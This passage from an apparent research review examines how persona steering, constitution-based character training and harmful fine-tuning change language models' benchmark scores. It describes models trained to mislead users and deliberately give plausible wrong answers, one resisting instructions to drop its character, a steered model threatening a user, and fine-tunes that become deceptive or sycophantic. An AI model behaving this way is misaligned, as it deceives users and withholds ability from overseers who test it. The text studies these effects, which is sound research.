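On IFEval, the shared part is at least 10.9 points for every trait and the gap is at most 4.2, so almost all of the improvement is common to opposite characters. Chen and colleagues conclude that persona induction enhances instruction following, but prompted personas can have the reverse effect. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same tasks with and without a professional role, such as cardiologist, and added conditions that a program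 could check with IFEval's rules. The role lowered compliance rates by 17 to 30 points in every model. A professional role differs from a personality trait, but the result makes it less likely that taking on a character improves instruction following in general.

Steering may have raised the IFEval scores by changing the form of the responses, such as their length or layout, in a way that happens to satisfy more of the conditions. The unsteered scores may also understate what the models can do. With the best setting for each benchmark, Llama-3-8B rose from 39.9% to 62.5% on IFEval and from 30.1% to 42.0% on GPQA. Steering cannot add expert-level scientific knowledge to a model, so the unsteered Llama probably already had knowledge that its score didn't reflect. Taking the best of ten settings exaggerates the gain, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a 12-point gain on GPQA's 448 questions.

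The loss on BBH could be temporary damage to reasoning while the steering is active, or a failure to give answers in the required format. Chen and colleagues loosened the answer-extraction rules on GSM8K because they expected variations in format, but they do not mention doing so for BBH. They also do not report the steering strength, a coherence score, or how many responses lacked a readable answer.

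A more limited intervention can be much less harmful. When Deng and colleagues ran general benchmarks on their own steered models, most scores fell only slightly. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) tests trait vectors in the residual stream, using the largest coefficient that kept average fluency at 3.5 out of 5 or higher. Steering towards high openness changed MMLU accuracy from 69.3% to 69.7% and accuracy on 500 ARC-Challenge questions from 84% to 82%, both within the margin of error. However, the change in the trait was also fairly small. In Llama-3-8B, the study's main model, openness rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 out of 5.

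Chen and colleagues report no matched control, such as boosting and silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons by similar amounts. Without one, the intervention itself remains the most likely explanation for the part of the effect shared by all ten settings, because those settings have no single character in common.

### The gap between high and low traits

The gaps between high and low settings are smaller than the largest losses, but some are consistent. The table averages these gaps over models and benchmarks, in percentage points. The average gap keeps each result's sign, so gaps in opposite directions cancel out, while the average size ignores the sign. The last column gives the trait scores that Deng and colleagues measured on Llama-3-8B.

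| Trait | Average gap, high minus low | Average size of the gap | Share of results in the same direction as the average | Trait score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +11.2 | 12.0 | 90.5% | 8.50 |
| Extraversion | +10.4 | 11.7 | 90.5% | 9.86 |
| Agreeableness | +6.5 | 8.1 | 73.8% | 9.64 |
| Conscientiousness | +5.8 | 6.3 | 88.1% | 9.25 |
| Neuroticism | −1.9 | 4.0 | 57.1% | 9.92 |

For openness and extraversion, the high setting beat the low one in about nine of ten comparisons, which is too consistent to be noise. For neuroticism, the direction was barely more consistent than chance. A stronger trait does not produce a wider gap between the two settings, since neuroticism had the highest trait score and the smallest gap, while openness had the lowest trait score and the largest gap.

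The gap between the high and low settings isolates the trait only if both disturb the model equally. This is easy to arrange with a steering vector because αv and −αv have the same length. With neurons, the high setting boosts one group and the low setting boosts another, and these groups may differ in size, normal activity and importance for reasoning. Chen and colleagues do not report the group sizes. Low extraversion may have lowered BBH scores the most simply because its neurons matter more for other tasks.

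The gap could also come from a difference in style. Deng and colleagues read some of their models' responses and found that the highly conscientious version explained its answers in detail, and its scores improved on every task. The highly neurotic version expressed anxiety and doubt in its explanations, and its scores fell the most. An introverted character might similarly write out fewer of the steps that help a model solve a BBH problem. The model would then still have the ability, but the character's style would limit its use. Requiring the same written steps from both characters would test this, but neither study did so.

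The effects also varied with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on BBH and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, while the effect on IFEval stayed strong at every size. The smallest models' scores could not fall far, since the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored only 11.7% on BBH before steering. But the 14-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% unsteered, so a low starting score cannot explain the small effects there. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models develop more robust ways of reasoning. However, they did not measure how strongly the models showed the trait, and Deng and colleagues had tested the method only on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, adjusting γ for each. The 14-billion-parameter model may have kept its score because the steering was relatively weak and induced less of the trait.

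Chen and colleagues also tried to exploit the differences between settings. For each new question, their routing method finds the most similar question in a reference set and recommends every trait setting that answered it correctly. With Llama-3-8B, the method scored 78.7% on MuSR, against 54.1% for the best single setting. However, it gets credit if any recommended setting solves the new question, while a real user would have to choose one. On a four-option test, ten independent random guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time. Even with this advantage, the method scored below the unsteered model on BBH and GSM8K.

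### The comparison with human personality

Chen and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that personality affects cognition in language models much as it does in people. They draw on psychological theories that link openness to exploring ideas, conscientiousness to pursuing goals, and neuroticism to anxiety that takes up working memory. They use these theories to predict which pole of a trait should do better on a benchmark, and 14 of 19 predictions matched the direction of the result. The results agree across models from different developers, which gives this interpretation some support because a quirk of a single model could not produce that agreement.

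If the predictions were independent, coin tosses would match at least 14 of the 19 only about 3% of the time, but they are not independent. For openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, the theories mostly predict that the high setting will do better than the low one, so many predictions would come true together if the low settings did more damage for any reason. The published breakdown is also inconsistent with the total of 19. Match rates of 87.5% for openness, 87.5% for conscientiousness and 57.1% for neuroticism require at least 8, 8 and 7 comparisons, or at least 23 in total.

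The comparison with people also leaves out the unsteered model. High openness lowered the BBH score below that baseline, though by less than low openness did. If high openness improved reasoning, the score should have risen. The human evidence is a correlation of about 0.35 between openness and intelligence across people, which does not show that making someone less open would impair their reasoning. A simpler explanation fits the results at least as well: the intervention disrupts reasoning in all ten settings, and the low settings either disrupt it more or produce characters that explain less.

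## Characters trained from a written constitution

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI give their assistants a character through extra training, but they have not published their full methods. Maiya and colleagues developed an open method for small models that starts from a written description of the character. They used it to train the misaligned Llama 3.1 8B that lost 13.5 points on MMLU. Kinder characters trained the same way can serve as a control. If they keep their scores, the training procedure alone does not explain the loss.

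### From constitution to adapter

Maiya and colleagues describe each character in a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for a humorous assistant. They wrote eleven: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, misaligned, and "flourishing", a candid assistant that puts the good of humanity first. They trained each character into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B.

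The first stage uses a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, as a teacher. The teacher receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of general and character-related questions in character. The model in training answers the same questions in its usual manner. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to prefer the teacher's answer y⁺ to its own answer y⁻ by minimising

loss = −log σ(β · [log (p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log (p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

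Here p is the probability of an answer under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the teacher's answer becomes more probable relative to the model's own. The researchers added a penalty for drifting from the original model's token probabilities, which may have limited the damage to other abilities.

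In the second stage, the model writes about itself. It answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, including a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers then fine-tune the model on these 12,000 transcripts. Each stage trains a LoRA adapter, and the released adapter merges the two.

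The second stage made the characters more persistent. To test this, the researchers had the original model answer a question, then asked the trained model to "Tell me more". They measured how well a classifier could identify the character from the second reply. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.79 after the first stage to 0.95 after the second on Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 on Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 on Gemma.

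The first stage probably matters more for test scores, because its pairs of answers can differ in accuracy as well as manner. For the loving character, both answers are usually correct, so the model learns mainly a change of tone. For the misaligned character, the teacher's answer is often subtly wrong, while the model's own answer is an honest attempt. DPO then trains the model to make its own, often correct, answers less probable.

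### Benchmark scores

Maiya and colleagues tested the capabilities of three of the eleven characters. They used TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and two tests of common sense, WinoGrande and HellaSwag. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. The table gives accuracy in per cent with standard errors.

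| Model and character | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | |
| Original | 45.9 ± 1.2 | 72.6 ± 1.3 | 60.8 ± 0.5 | 59.2 ± 1.4 | 67.4 ± 3.3 |
| Flourishing | 42.9 ± 1.1 | 71.5 ± 1.3 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 56.0 ± 1.5 | 64.1 ± 3.4 |
| Loving | 45.4 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 1.3 | 58.6 ± 0.5 | 58.4 ± 1.4 | 65.3 ± 3.4 |
| Misaligned | 34.1 ± 1.1 | 68.8 ± 1.3 | 56.7 ± 0.5 | 41.9 ± 1.4 | 53.9 ± 3.6 |
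| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | | | | | |
| Original | 54.7 ± 1.2 | 59.5 ± 1.4 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 59.0 ± 1.4 | 74.1 ± 3.1 |
| Flourishing | 47.9 ± 1.2 | 70.2 ± 1.3 | 60.4 ± 0.5 | 61.3 ± 1.4 | 74.2 ± 3.1 |
| Loving | 47.4 ± 1.2 | 70.0 ± 1.3 | 59.3 ± 0.5 | 60.5 ± 1.4 | 74.4 ± 3.1 |
| Misaligned | 35.6 ± 1.1 | 67.2 ± 1.3 | 58.2 ± 0.5 | 52.7 ± 1.5 | 73.5 ± 3.1 |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | | | | | |
| Original | 43.9 ± 1.2 | 61.2 ± 1.4 | 50.1 ± 0.5 | 59.0 ± 1.4 | 60.6 ± 3.5 |
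| Flourishing | 44.5 ± 1.1 | 62.7 ± 1.4 | 56.1 ± 0.5 | 57.3 ± 1.4 | 59.5 ± 3.5 |
| Loving | 46.6 ± 1.2 | 64.6 ± 1.3 | 55.4 ± 0.5 | 57.2 ± 1.4 | 59.2 ± 3.5 |
| Misaligned | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 61.8 ± 1.4 | 53.8 ± 0.5 | 49.3 ± 1.5 | 56.8 ± 3.5 |

The two benign characters lost little knowledge. Their MMLU scores fell by 2 to 3 points on Llama and about 1 point on Gemma, and did not fall on Qwen. The clearest exception is TruthfulQA on Qwen, where both characters' scores fell by about 7 points, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. Maiya and colleagues nevertheless write that only the misaligned character produced notable reductions.

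The standard errors for MMLU look too large. The test has about 14,000 questions, so a score of 67% should have a standard error of about 0.4 points. An error of 3.3 points would be normal for a single subject with 200 questions, which suggests that the software averaged the errors of the 57 subjects. With the smaller error, the flourishing Llama's loss of 3.3 points is probably real, though small. Qwen's change of 0.6 points under the misaligned character could still be due to chance.

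Training Qwen on any of the three characters raised its WinoGrande score, by more than 10 points for the benign characters and almost 8 for the misaligned one. Conversations about values and personality are unlikely to teach a model to resolve ambiguous words, so the test probably understated the original Qwen's ability. A likelihood score can therefore change a lot without a matching change in ability, which is also a reason for caution about the score drops.

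The benign scores could also look good partly because the character was weak during the test. The LessWrong post *character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested ten of the characters in models working as agents, which used simulated tools and eventually sent an email. A classifier identified the characters with an F1 score of 0.86 to 0.94 from ordinary chat responses, but only 0.29 to 0.55 from the emails. A further experiment suggested that most of this gap came from the agent setting and some from the email format. MMLU questions with five solved examples don't look like chat either, and Maiya and colleagues did not measure how much of the character was present when models answered them. Their results show that installing a benign character leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, but a model might still perform worse while expressing the character.

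### Explaining the misaligned character's losses

On Llama, the misaligned character's scores fell far more than the benign characters' did. Its ARC-Challenge score fell by 17.3 points, almost nine times the standard error of the difference, while the benign characters lost 3.2 and 0.8. On MMLU, it lost 13.5 points and the benign characters lost an average of 2.7, so about 11 points of its loss are attributable to something specific to its training. The benign characters are a good control for the training procedure because they were trained with the same teacher, general questions and adapter size. However, the comparison can't show whether malice or inaccuracy caused the extra loss, because the misaligned character's training contained both.

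Maiya and colleagues think the inaccuracy may be responsible, since the misaligned constitution tells the character to give misleading information. The character is malicious in a subtler way than models that become misaligned after training on insecure code. When a user says they have had enough of their husband, the misaligned Llama asks leading questions about how suffocating the marriage is rather than suggesting murder. A character like this has a reason to give plausible wrong answers on an exam.

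The pattern across benchmarks partly supports this explanation. In all three models, the misaligned character's scores fell more on TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, which depend on factual knowledge, than on WinoGrande and HellaSwag. The experiment by Su and colleagues also supports it, because models trained on responses that were evil but not incorrect kept their MMLU scores.

The explanation does not account for the differences between models. All three learned from the same constitution and teacher, yet the misaligned Qwen lost 0.6 points on MMLU and the misaligned Gemma lost 3.8. Qwen may have taken on the character less fully, since its characters were the hardest to identify in the follow-up test. But Gemma's characters were as easy to identify as Llama's, and Gemma lost less than a third as much as Llama on MMLU. The F1 scores from the follow-up test are averages over all the characters,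 so the scores for the misaligned character may differ.

The format of the tests may also contribute. LightEval, the software Maiya and colleagues used, usually scores ARC-Challenge by the probability of each option's full text and MMLU by the probability of each option's letter. Training on plausible falsehoods could make false sentences more probable while barely affecting the choice between letters. That would lower ARC-Challenge scores more than MMLU scores, which is what happened in all three models. It would help explain why Qwen lost 6.3 points on ARC-Challenge and almost nothing on MMLU, but not why Llama lost so much on both.

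### Gated or lost knowledge

The training objective gives some reason to suspect that Llama's knowledge is gated. DPO rewarded the model for preferring a subtly wrong answer to the one it would normally give, and a general way to do this is to recognise the right answer and avoid it. The first stage also used only about 6 million tokens, which could not have covered MMLU's 57 subjects in any depth. A loss across the whole test is therefore unlikely to come from learning thousands of specific falsehoods. It could still come from general damage to how the model retrieves facts, and the published scores, which are well above chance, do not rule that out.

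Without any new training, researchers could check where the misaligned Llama ranks the correct option by probability on questions that it got wrong but the original Llama answered correctly. The correct option should often come last if the model avoids correct answers, but should come second, third and last about equally often if the model has lost the knowledge.

The first-stage adapters are also public for at least ten of the characters. If the misaligned Llama's full drop in capability were already present after that stage, the teacher's answers would be the likely cause. If the drop appeared only after the second stage, the more likely cause would be the model's own writing about its character, which contains few exam-like facts.

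Telling the misaligned model to answer honestly would be a more direct test, but Maiya and colleagues designed the characters to resist such instructions. They told the models to drop their character in eight ways, including "Respond in the style of a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", and the fully trained characters persisted more than the others they compared. Brief retraining on harmless conversations would therefore remove the character more reliably before testing the model on MMLU again.

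A longer prompt can suppress misaligned behaviour in at least one misaligned model. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested the loving, sarcastic and misaligned versions of Qwen with system prompts containing each of the three constitutions. Other models judged which responses fitted a given constitution better. On the misaligned constitution, the prompt explained 57% of the variation in scores and the training 43%, excluding any interaction between them. The loving prompt removed most of the misaligned behaviour. This makes an honest-prompt test seem feasible, but the experiment measured values, not knowledge, and it used Qwen, the model that had almost no MMLU loss to recover. It is also unclear which adapters the paper tested, because the main text refers to the rank-64 adapters released by Maiya and colleagues, while the appendix lists rank 16.

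Inducing the misaligned character by prompt alone would avoid any damage from training, but it did not work on Qwen. With the misaligned constitution as its system prompt, the original model kept giving ethical answers, and its score for goodness rose slightly. A low test score would therefore be weak evidence about the misaligned character, because the prompt barely produces it.

No one seems to have published a test of whether the misaligned Llama still has its knowledge. The LessWrong post left out the misaligned character because its author could not access the adapter, which Maiya and colleagues restrict for safety. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, a replication of the method on Llama 3.1 8B, did not test any character on MMLU or GSM8K. *Context Awareness* further fine-tuned all eleven characters on narrow harmful data, but mainly measured how often they then gave misaligned answers.

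### The comparison with steering

Maiya and colleagues also induced these characters with activation steering. They collected ordinary and in-character responses to the prompt "please talk about anything", and used the main direction of difference between the two sets of activations as the steering vector. They added this vector to the residual stream at every layer in the middle three-quarters of the network, so the additions accumulate in the later layers.

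The researchers chose the steering coefficients by hand: 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. The steered characters were often recognisable but exaggerated. When asked whether vaccines are a way for doctors to make money, the Llama steered to be sarcastic replied partly in capital letters and joined dozens of words with hyphens. The Llama trained to be sarcastic gave a readable, mocking answer.

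To measure the difference, the researchers had GLM 4.5 Air choose the more coherent of two responses to each of the same 500 prompts, given the intended character. They kept only the pairs where the judge made the same choice after they swapped the order of the responses. The trained characters won the following shares of these comparisons.

| Trained character compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
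|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 78.4% ± 5.2 | 94.4% ± 2.4 | 82.1% ± 6.8 |
| Prompting | 89.2% ± 4.2 | 93.4% ± 4.4 | 56.5% ± 6.2 |
| First training stage only | 77.0% ± 4.1 | 75.4% ± 3.4 | 87.9% ± 3.1 |

The judge is the same model that wrote the teacher's answers, so it may favour responses that resemble its own. But the capitals and endless hyphens suggest that at least some of the advantage over steering is real. Some may also come from the choice of steering coefficients. Lower coefficients might have given more coherent text with a weaker character, and the researchers did not compare the methods at equal trait strength.

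Maiya and colleagues did not run the steered characters on MMLU or the other capability benchmarks, though they cite other studies in which stronger steering lowered MMLU scores. Their results therefore support the claim that training produced more coherent characters than this form of steering, but do not show which method preserved more knowledge. A character can be coherent and still have lost knowledge, as the trained misaligned Llama wrote convincing prose despite a large drop in its MMLU score.

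### Scaling an adapter

The trained characters in the benchmark table all have a single strength, the one that training produced. But multiplying an adapter's update by a scale s can make the character weaker or stronger:

W′ = W + s·BA

Above s = 1, the change is larger than the one training produced. Adding several scaled updates to the same weights combines their traits.

Luke Baines and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, tested this with a modified version of Maiya and colleagues' method. For each of the Big Five traits, they trained one adapter to amplify it and one to suppress it. They used six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In their version, the teacher writes both the preferred and the rejected answer, so the two differ mainly in the trait and no longer reflect differences in style or accuracy between the teacher and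 the model in training.

At normal scale, the adapters shifted their intended traits with little or no loss on capability tests. Each trait generally shifted more as the scale increased. The researchers also applied five adapters to Llama 3.1 8B at once, one for each trait, with random scales. MMLU accuracy mostly held up until the scales added up to about 2. Beyond that, large losses became much more likely, although their size depended on which adapters were combined.

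Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) had found a similar limit in *Personality Vector*, using a different method and test. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on 10,000 dialogues for each high or low trait, then subtracted the original weights to get a "personality vector", a weight change they could scale like an adapter. A single vector did not noticeably affect performance on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, at any scale up to 2. With five vectors, performance fell once the scales added up to more than 2, so they limited each vector to a scale of 0.4 in combinations.

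Across the full range of scales, a single vector varied agreeableness from 1.1 to 4.9 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for neuron steering. At scale 2, the low-agreeableness model called the user a pawn and threatened to discard them "like the trash you are". It still followed instructions about as well as the original model, so an extreme manner does not necessarily reduce this ability.

The size of the change in weights does not fully explain why combinations fail sooner. Suppose that five vectors have equal length and that each pair has a cosine similarity of c, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At scale s each, their sum has a length of

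s · √(5 + 20c)

times the length of one vector. Sun and colleagues found similarities above 0.3. With c = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the scales add up to 2.5 but the combined length is only about 1.7, less than that of a single vector at scale 2. The more likely problem is interference, since each vector changes weights that the others also rely on. The traits themselves became harder to control in combination, too. The correlation between the scale and the measured trait fell from above 0.9 for single vectors to about 0.58 for five. Randomly dropping half of each vector's changes and enlarging the rest raised it to about 0.65.

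Strong scaling probably causes damage much as a large steering coefficient does, because the shift s·BAx grows with s. Training optimised the updates at only one scale, so they may not work well together at twice that strength. Baines and colleagues also found that the traits survived when they reduced the adapters to rank 1, the form closest to a steering vector.

Larger models lost much less MMLU accuracy as the scale increased. This may mean that they tolerate changes to their weights better, but there is less evidence about their characters. Outside Llama 3.1 8B, the main tests were MMLU and a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, and the researchers skipped some of the more expensive ratings of written responses. The questionnaire measures how a model describes itself, which can differ from how it behaves, as Fitz and colleagues' results with GPT-4.1 showed. A larger model could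 therefore keep its MMLU score partly because its behaviour changed less.

Lower scores at high scales may reflect the answer format rather than lost knowledge. Baines and colleagues note that a verbose character may be unlikely to answer with just a letter, which affects capability tests as well as questionnaires. Their scoring program uses the probabilities of the letters A to D, which are a poor guide to what such a character knows. Measuring the total probability of the four letters at each scale would help separate this problem from real damage.

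### The effect of the training itself

Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter using the same procedure but no target character. Its constitution instructed the model not to vary on any Big Five trait. The control still changed the model's behaviour. When a user wrongly objected to a correct answer, for example, it increased Llama's rate of unnecessary apologies almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. It also affected how much frustration Gemma 3 27B expressed when given impossible puzzles.

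One possible cause is that an instruction not to vary also describes a character, perhaps a bland and accommodating one. Another is that the procedure changes every adapter in a similar way. In an analysis of the weights, one direction clearly separated the original Llama from all ten trait adapters. The researchers tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along this direction, but the traits disappeared. The effects of the procedure and the trait may therefore be hard to separate by simple subtraction.

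Sun and colleagues' results suggest that such a shared component can be large. Subtracting a vector for low openness should make a model more open, but openness fell from 4.24 to 3.44. All five traits fell below their original level in this test, although the paper describes the scores as increasing. The models also began answering personality questions with disclaimers that they were AIs without feelings. Even vectors for opposite traits pointed in partly similar directions, probably because all the training dialogues taught the same conversational style. Subtracting any of them removed some of that style along with the trait.

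In *Persona Cartography*, by contrast, adapters for opposite traits pointed in partly opposite directions, and reversing the high-neuroticism adapter had a similar effect to applying the low-neuroticism one. This is probably because the paired answers came from a single teacher, which cancels much of what the two sides have in common, as subtraction does when researchers compute a steering vector. The control adapter still has side effects, so the cancellation is incomplete. A model with a control adapter at the same scale is therefore the better baseline for capability tests.

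## Emergently misaligned models across eight base models and thirteen datasets

In their description of a misaligned character, Maiya and colleagues asked it to mislead. Emergent misalignment arises without such a description, and the resulting character may or may not keep the model's abilities. Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark to measure misaligned behaviour and abilities separately. They applied it to 104 LoRA fine-tunes, one for each combination of eight open-weight models and thirteen harmful datasets.

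### How EMERGE measures misalignment

The datasets contain insecure code, wrong answers on subjects such as law, finance and maths, misaligned political opinions, and evil, sycophantic or hallucinated responses. For each model and dataset, Domingues and colleagues trained one rank-32 adapter for one pass through the data. They also trained a matched control with the same settings on good answers to the same prompts, except that the control for insecure code used secure code that shares fewer than 5% of its prompts.

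The benchmark has 3,202 prompts, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. The researchers removed prompts on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice has only learned its task if it gives more of it. They sampled ten responses to each remaining prompt. Two judge models scored every response from 0 to 100 for the behaviour and, separately, for coherence. A response counts as coherent if its coherence score is above 50, and a coherent response counts as misaligned if its behaviour score is below 30.

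The models differ in how often they misbehave before any training, so a raw increase can be misleading. Domingues and colleagues therefore divide the increase by the largest increase that was possible:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every response is now misaligned. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave discriminatory answers 12.3% of the time before training and 41.5% afterwards, averaged over the datasets. The rate rose by 29.2 points out of a possible 87.7, so the shift is 0.292 / 0.877 = 0.333. The model's deception rate rose by only 23.7 points, but the shift is larger, at 0.446, because the rate was already 46% before training.

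The researchers measured the change in capability by averaging the score changes on three benchmarks, using 500 ARC-Challenge questions, 200 GSM8K questions and 200 IFEval tasks. They flag a result as potentially confounded if capability falls by more than 5 points while misalignment rises, because lost ability may account for some of the apparent misalignment.

### Capability and coherence by model

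The table shows each model's results averaged over the thirteen datasets. The misalignment shift is also averaged over the eight behaviours. The last two columns show changes in percentage points.

| Model | Misalignment shift | Capability | Share of coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
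| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability. Two of these, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, are weak evidence that a model can become broadly misaligned and keep its abilities, because they barely became misaligned. Qwen3.8-27B's misalignment rate rose from 13.5% to 13.7%, and most of Gemma-4-31B's small shift comes from deception alone. The other four, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B, are better evidence. Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest misalignment shift of the eight models and lost only 1.7 points.

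Qwen3.8-27B seems to have learned nothing from the training data. After training on hallucinated answers, it hallucinated no more often than before, while the first six models in the table had shifts of 0.48 to 0.99 on the same check. The check used only 23 questions, because the researchers had removed any about subjects in the training data. Domingues and colleagues suggest the model's architecture is responsible, because only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention and the adapter left the mechanism that replaces it in the other 48 unchanged. But the adapter did change the feed-forward matrices in all 64 layers, and the researchers cite earlier work that induced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. Perhaps the learning rate was too low for this model. Whatever the cause, its unchanged capability scores are weak evidence about misaligned characters.

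Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B both exceeded the 5-point limit. They lost similar amounts of capability, but Ministral's misalignment shift was more than twice as large, so capability loss alone doesn't determine how misaligned a model appears. Size doesn't explain the losses well, because although Gemma-3-4B is the smallest model, Qwen3-8B is smaller than Ministral and lost no capability.

Each fine-tune used a single random seed, and the published confidence intervals cover only variation from the choice of test prompts. A second training run could give a different result for any one combination of model and dataset. The averages in the table are more reliable because each covers thirteen runs, but all thirteen are compared with one baseline score from the same few hundred questions, so gains of about 1 point are probably noise.

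Coherence fell even where capability did not. Qwen3-8B had the largest drop in its share of coherent responses, 26.5 percentage points, although its capability score rose slightly. ARC-Challenge cannot detect incoherent writing because the researchers scored it by likelihood. But GSM8K and IFEval require written responses, so the model could still produce usable text for maths problems and formatting tasks. The incoherence must have been concentrated in its responses to the open-ended prompts.

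A falling coherence rate could also distort the misalignment rate, because Domingues and colleagues score only coherent responses. If a model becomes incoherent mainly on harmless topics, the remaining responses will look more misaligned than the full set. They checked for this by recalculating the shifts using only prompts with scorable responses both before and after training, and the ordering of the results did not change.

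### Capability by training dataset

The losses depend heavily on the training data. The next table gives the change in each test score in percentage points, averaged over the eight models. An asterisk marks results that Domingues and colleagues excluded from their capability average because the training data covers the subject of the test.

| Training data | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
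| Wrong legal advice | −10.6 | −5.6 | −0.3 |
| Wrong financial advice | −4.1 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Bad medical advice | −4.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Wrong car advice | −0.2 | −3.6 | +1.8 |
| Wrong career advice | −0.5 | −3.1 | +0.4 |
| Wrong education advice | −0.4 | −2.8 | −0.9 |
| Wrong science answers | −1.9* | −3.7 | −3.6 |
| Wrong maths answers | −0.3 | −22.6* | +0.7 |
| Insecure code | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
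| Political opinions | −0.2 | +1.1 | −1.0 |
| Evil responses | −4.1* | −6.1 | +0.4 |
| Hallucinated answers | −0.2* | +1.5* | +0.8 |
| Sycophantic responses | −0.3* | +1.9 | +1.8 |

The models kept their ability to follow instructions in almost every case. IFEval scores changed by an average of −0.1 points, and only the science dataset lowered the score by more than 1 point. Knowledge and arithmetic were retained less consistently. Training on wrong legal advice lowered the score on ARC-Challenge, a school science test unrelated to law, by 10.6 points. Wrong advice about cars, careers and education had almost no effect on the same test, so training on wrong answers does not generally cause such a drop. In the legal case, training on plausible falsehoods may have made false options more probable, as with Maiya and colleagues' misaligned character.

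Part of the loss on GSM8K could come from a change in style. Domingues and colleagues limited these responses to 320 tokens, and a model that had become wordier might reach the limit before giving its answer. They do not report how many responses lacked an answer.

Larger misalignment shifts did not always come with larger capability losses. Training on sycophantic responses and hallucinated answers produced average shifts of 0.33 and 0.31, with no meaningful drop in capability. Training on wrong financial advice produced less than half as much misalignment but lowered scores on the three tests by an average of 3.2 points. The comparison is slightly unfair because the averages for the sycophancy and hallucination datasets leave out three behaviours, including two on which models generally changed little. It still suggests that capability loss depends more on the content of the examples than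 on how misaligned the model becomes.

The maths dataset shows why a study needs a broad measure of misalignment as well as a capability test. Models trained on it lost 22.6 points on GSM8K but almost nothing on the other two tests. None of their responses counted as misaligned on the eight open-ended questions that most research on emergent misalignment uses, but their responses to EMERGE's larger set of prompts showed a deception shift of 0.31. A researcher using only GSM8K and the eight questions would have concluded that the training had damaged the models' arithmetic without changing their character.

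The matched controls show that fine-tuning itself did little harm to capability. Across all models and datasets, the harmful fine-tunes lost an average of 1.36 points and the controls gained 0.14. The controls' average misalignment shift was −0.02, compared with 0.23 for the harmful fine-tunes. The exception was Ministral trained on secure code, which had a shift of 0.275. Training on code of any kind may therefore account for some of Ministral's misalignment after insecure code, or Ministral may simply be a fragile model. Its controls' capability scores would help settle this, but Domingues and colleagues report control scores only as an average over all eight models.

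### Confusing misalignment with lost ability

Lost capability can make a model look misaligned. EMERGE counts a response as a hallucination if it contradicts the correct answer, so an error caused by lost knowledge gets the same score as a fabrication. A model that has lost a fact may also give in to a user who disputes it, which counts as sycophancy. On dangerous requests, lost capability could make a model look less misaligned, because a model without the relevant chemistry knowledge can't give working instructions.

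Misalignment can also look like capability loss. If training on bad advice teaches a model to give wrong answers on purpose, EMERGE would flag its low ARC-Challenge score as potentially confounded, even though the score would be a symptom of misalignment. The 5-point rule shows only that misalignment and low scores occur together, not which caused the other.

Before EMERGE, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) raised this problem in *Position*, which argues that many studies of human-like misalignment claim more than their evidence supports. One of their concerns is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities while it learns something new. They point out that fine-tuning might degrade a model's reasoning, or its earlier safety training, without giving it a new persona. They note that Betley and colleagues' original work tested some standard capability benchmarks and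 found little loss, but they see few broader checks in later research.

Gupta and colleagues showed in two experiments how uncertain measured misalignment rates are. They scored the same responses with different judge models and slightly different cut-offs, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent responses were misaligned, and after training on answers about excrement, 4.5% were. A 5% rate after training on harmful data therefore doesn't show that the harm in the data contributed to the misalignment.

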